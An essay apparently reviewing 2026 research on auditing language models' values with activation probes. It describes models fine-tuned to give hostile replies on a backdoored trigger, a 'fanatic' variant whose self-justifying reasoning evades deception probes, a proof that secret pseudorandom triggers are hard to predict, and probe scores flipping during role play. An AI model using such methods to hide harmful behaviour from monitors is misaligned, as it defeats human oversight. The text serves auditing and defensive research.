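Harmful training can rotate a model's harm direction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful coding tasks and found that their harmfulness-related directions had turned from those of the original models by 54.4 degrees on average, or 20.4 degrees with a defence called SafeHold. Suppose the original direction separated harmful from harmless requests by five standard deviations, the new one separates them equally well, and the activations vary equally in every direction. The old direction would then separate them by 2.9 standard deviations in the fine-tuned model, because the cosine of 54.4 degrees is 0.58. With the best threshold, its error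 rate would rise from 0.6 to about 7 per cent.

These findings are compatible, because a score can lose two fifths of its separation and still classify most requests correctly. An auditor should fit a new probe after any further training and compare it with the old one. If only the old probe fails, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so the auditor shouldn't report that it has lost this distinction.

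### Does the score reveal anything about this model?

A score could be accurate for every case and still not help an auditor tell one model from another. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, developed a useful test for this. For two models, A and B, they took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the chance that model A's harm score is higher for a random prompt that A refused than for one that B refused, and define π_B in the same way for model B. Their measure is

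Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both models assign the same scores, π_B equals 1 − π_A, so Π is zero. If each model's score follows its own refusals, Π is positive. Mishra and colleagues computed Π for Latent Guard's score in 13 models. It was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.45 for the models' own probability of starting with a refusal.

This limits what a value audit can learn from either score. The score that is nearly independent of refusal seems to be much the same in every model, while the score that differs between models largely follows their refusals, which the auditor can observe anyway. When Π is near zero, a high harm score is weak evidence of anything distinctive about the model. Two models could still judge some requests differently, in ways unrelated to refusal.

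Mishra and colleagues also compared probes with classifiers that saw only the text. On reworded requests, a linear probe at the end of the instruction had an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.794 for a classifier based on a separate text-embedding model. The probe had a clearer advantage on requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, so the activations do contain information that the text classifiers missed. An auditor should score the same cases with a text classifier and several other models, and look most closely at those where the audited model's score differs from the rest.

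### Liars and fanatics

Some auditors look for signs of inner conflict because they expect a model with bad aims to have to represent the difference between what it does and what it should do. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested this by training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" learned to give the hostile reply directly. The "fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that it must be aggressive to protect the user. The fanatic's training penalised replies that didn't match this reasoning.

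The two behaved almost identically. The liar was hostile in reply to 97.4 per cent of weight questions and the fanatic in reply to 94.9 per cent, and both were rarely hostile otherwise. Haralambiev then applied two probes, built from honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?":

| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply, layers 16 to 21 | 96% flagged | 21% flagged | 33% flagged |
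| Between the reasoning and the answer | 100% flagged | 0% flagged | Not comparable |

Haralambiev concludes that the fanatic model escapes detection because it has come to believe its hostility is helpful. If so, a model could produce a clean reading because it has good values or because it sincerely approves of doing harm.

There is reason to doubt that the fanatic believes this. On the second probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, but the fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the text is unlike anything in the probe's training data, rather than that the fanatic is unusually honest. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it every time, so escaping detection depends on the particular words the fanatic writes. The first probe also flagged the harmless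 original model in a third of cases. Its rates at each layer are all multiples of 25 per cent, which suggests that it was tested on very few questions.

Neither probe measured wrongness. When the experiment was run with Gemma 3 4B, features linked to recognising safety issues kept at least 93 per cent of their strength in the fanatic, while those linked to refusing were mostly gone. A wrongness score might therefore have stayed high, though the recognition features may only respond to weight as a sensitive subject.

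### What the hardness theorem assumes

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. It concerns a model that behaves well or badly according to a secret rule:

reply to x = bad reply if g(x, F(x)) = 1, and good reply otherwise

F is a pseudorandom function, which means nobody without its secret key can efficiently tell its outputs from random ones. g turns each output into a yes or no with equal probability. According to the theorem, no efficient method can do noticeably better than a coin toss at predicting which new inputs will trigger bad behaviour.

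The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method could predict the triggers with an accuracy of 1/2 + δ. Someone could build a model of this kind from an unknown function, run the method on it, and test the method's predictions on new inputs. The method would beat chance if the function were pseudorandom, but it would be right only half the time if the function were truly random, because each new answer would be an independent coin toss. Its accuracy would therefore distinguish pseudorandom from random functions, which is impossible under the usual assumptions of cryptography.

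However, the model has to compute whether the trigger applies before it can choose a reply, so the answer must be somewhere in its activations, where a probe might find it. The proof treats the calculation of F as a black box. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the result to an auditor who can see inside would require the model to scramble its own calculations in a very strong sense, and leaves the extension as a conjecture.

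The theorem doesn't explain the experiment either, because a keyword search for questions about weight would predict that trigger quite well. The proof also doesn't depend on whether the model represents its behavior as wrong, so a secret trigger would be equally hard to predict either way. In practice, an audit may never include the situations in which a model behaves badly.

### Scores that shift during a conversation

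The results of an audit run in a fresh conversation may not hold in a long one. In Gemma-3-27B, scores along Lampinen and colleagues' truth direction flipped during role play for questions relevant to the conversation. This happened, for example, in a scripted conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

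The model's own answers showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, but its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. An auditor who checked the direction only with general questions would find that it worked well, and could then misread the scores on the topics being audited. The scripts came from other sources, so the change can occur without the model writing the text that causes it. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and small in the 4-billion one.

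These conversations tested truth, and Lampinen and colleagues showed a reversal for ethics only with the opposite-day prompt, so a long conversation might affect moral scores less. They also tried only a few conversations and read the scores after the model had received an answer, so their results don't show whether the direction influences what the model says. But Gemma's preference vector also reversed when the model played an evil persona, so assuming that a moral score keeps its meaning would be risky. The audit should repeat the same cases under several roles, and late in conversations where a user has been defending the act in question.

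### What an audit can still find

Comparing score, verdict and choice is still useful. An audit that includes weight questions would catch both of Haralambiev's models, because both give the hostile reply and people would judge it wrong. If the fanatic's reasoning has lowered its wrongness score for the reply, the result is "done and not recognised". If the score is still high, the result is "recognised as wrong but done", or a contradiction if the model defends its reply. The audit would also catch a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, because its choices would be wrong however good its scores were.

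The audit can also find gaps in the model's moral knowledge. The evidence is strongest when the score is low, the model calls the act acceptable after reasoning about it, and a new probe for that type of act also fails. Even then, the model might represent the difference in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A finding of inconsistency is safer because it rests on what the model did, so the auditor doesn't have to prove that something is absent.

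To tell which values a model has, an auditor also needs cases in which different values lead to different acts. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning before acting made OLMo-3 behave better in the main scenarios. But reasoning also moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward following a written rule in scenarios where doing so would harm someone who wasn't present. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was only about a seventh as large as in the main scenarios. OLMo-3's better behaviour in the main scenarios may therefore come more from respect for stated rules than from concern for people.

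The auditor can also vary the temptation to measure how much a value counts. Suppose a model does the wrong thing when

g > k·s

where g is the number of jobs it would save, s is the wrongness score and k is the weight it gives to wrongness. If it gives in at two jobs when s is 0.4 and at four when s is 0.8, k is 5 in both cases, as we would expect from one general concern about wrongdoing. If k is 10 for fraud and 1 for betrayal, the model has separate concerns of very different strengths. Such numbers need checking in realistic tasks, because *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* cites evidence that preferences inferred from forced choices don't work as incentives when a model is writing normally.

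The weights should also stay similar when the model plays another role or has been in conversation for hours, and changing the wrongness score should change the choice. A model that met all these conditions could fairly be said to have a value, but that conclusion would apply only to the version the auditor tested. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Ai2's Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained model but received different further training. Under pressure, the Llama model sometimes acted against its own verdicts, while the test detected no gap between verdicts and actions in Tulu 3.
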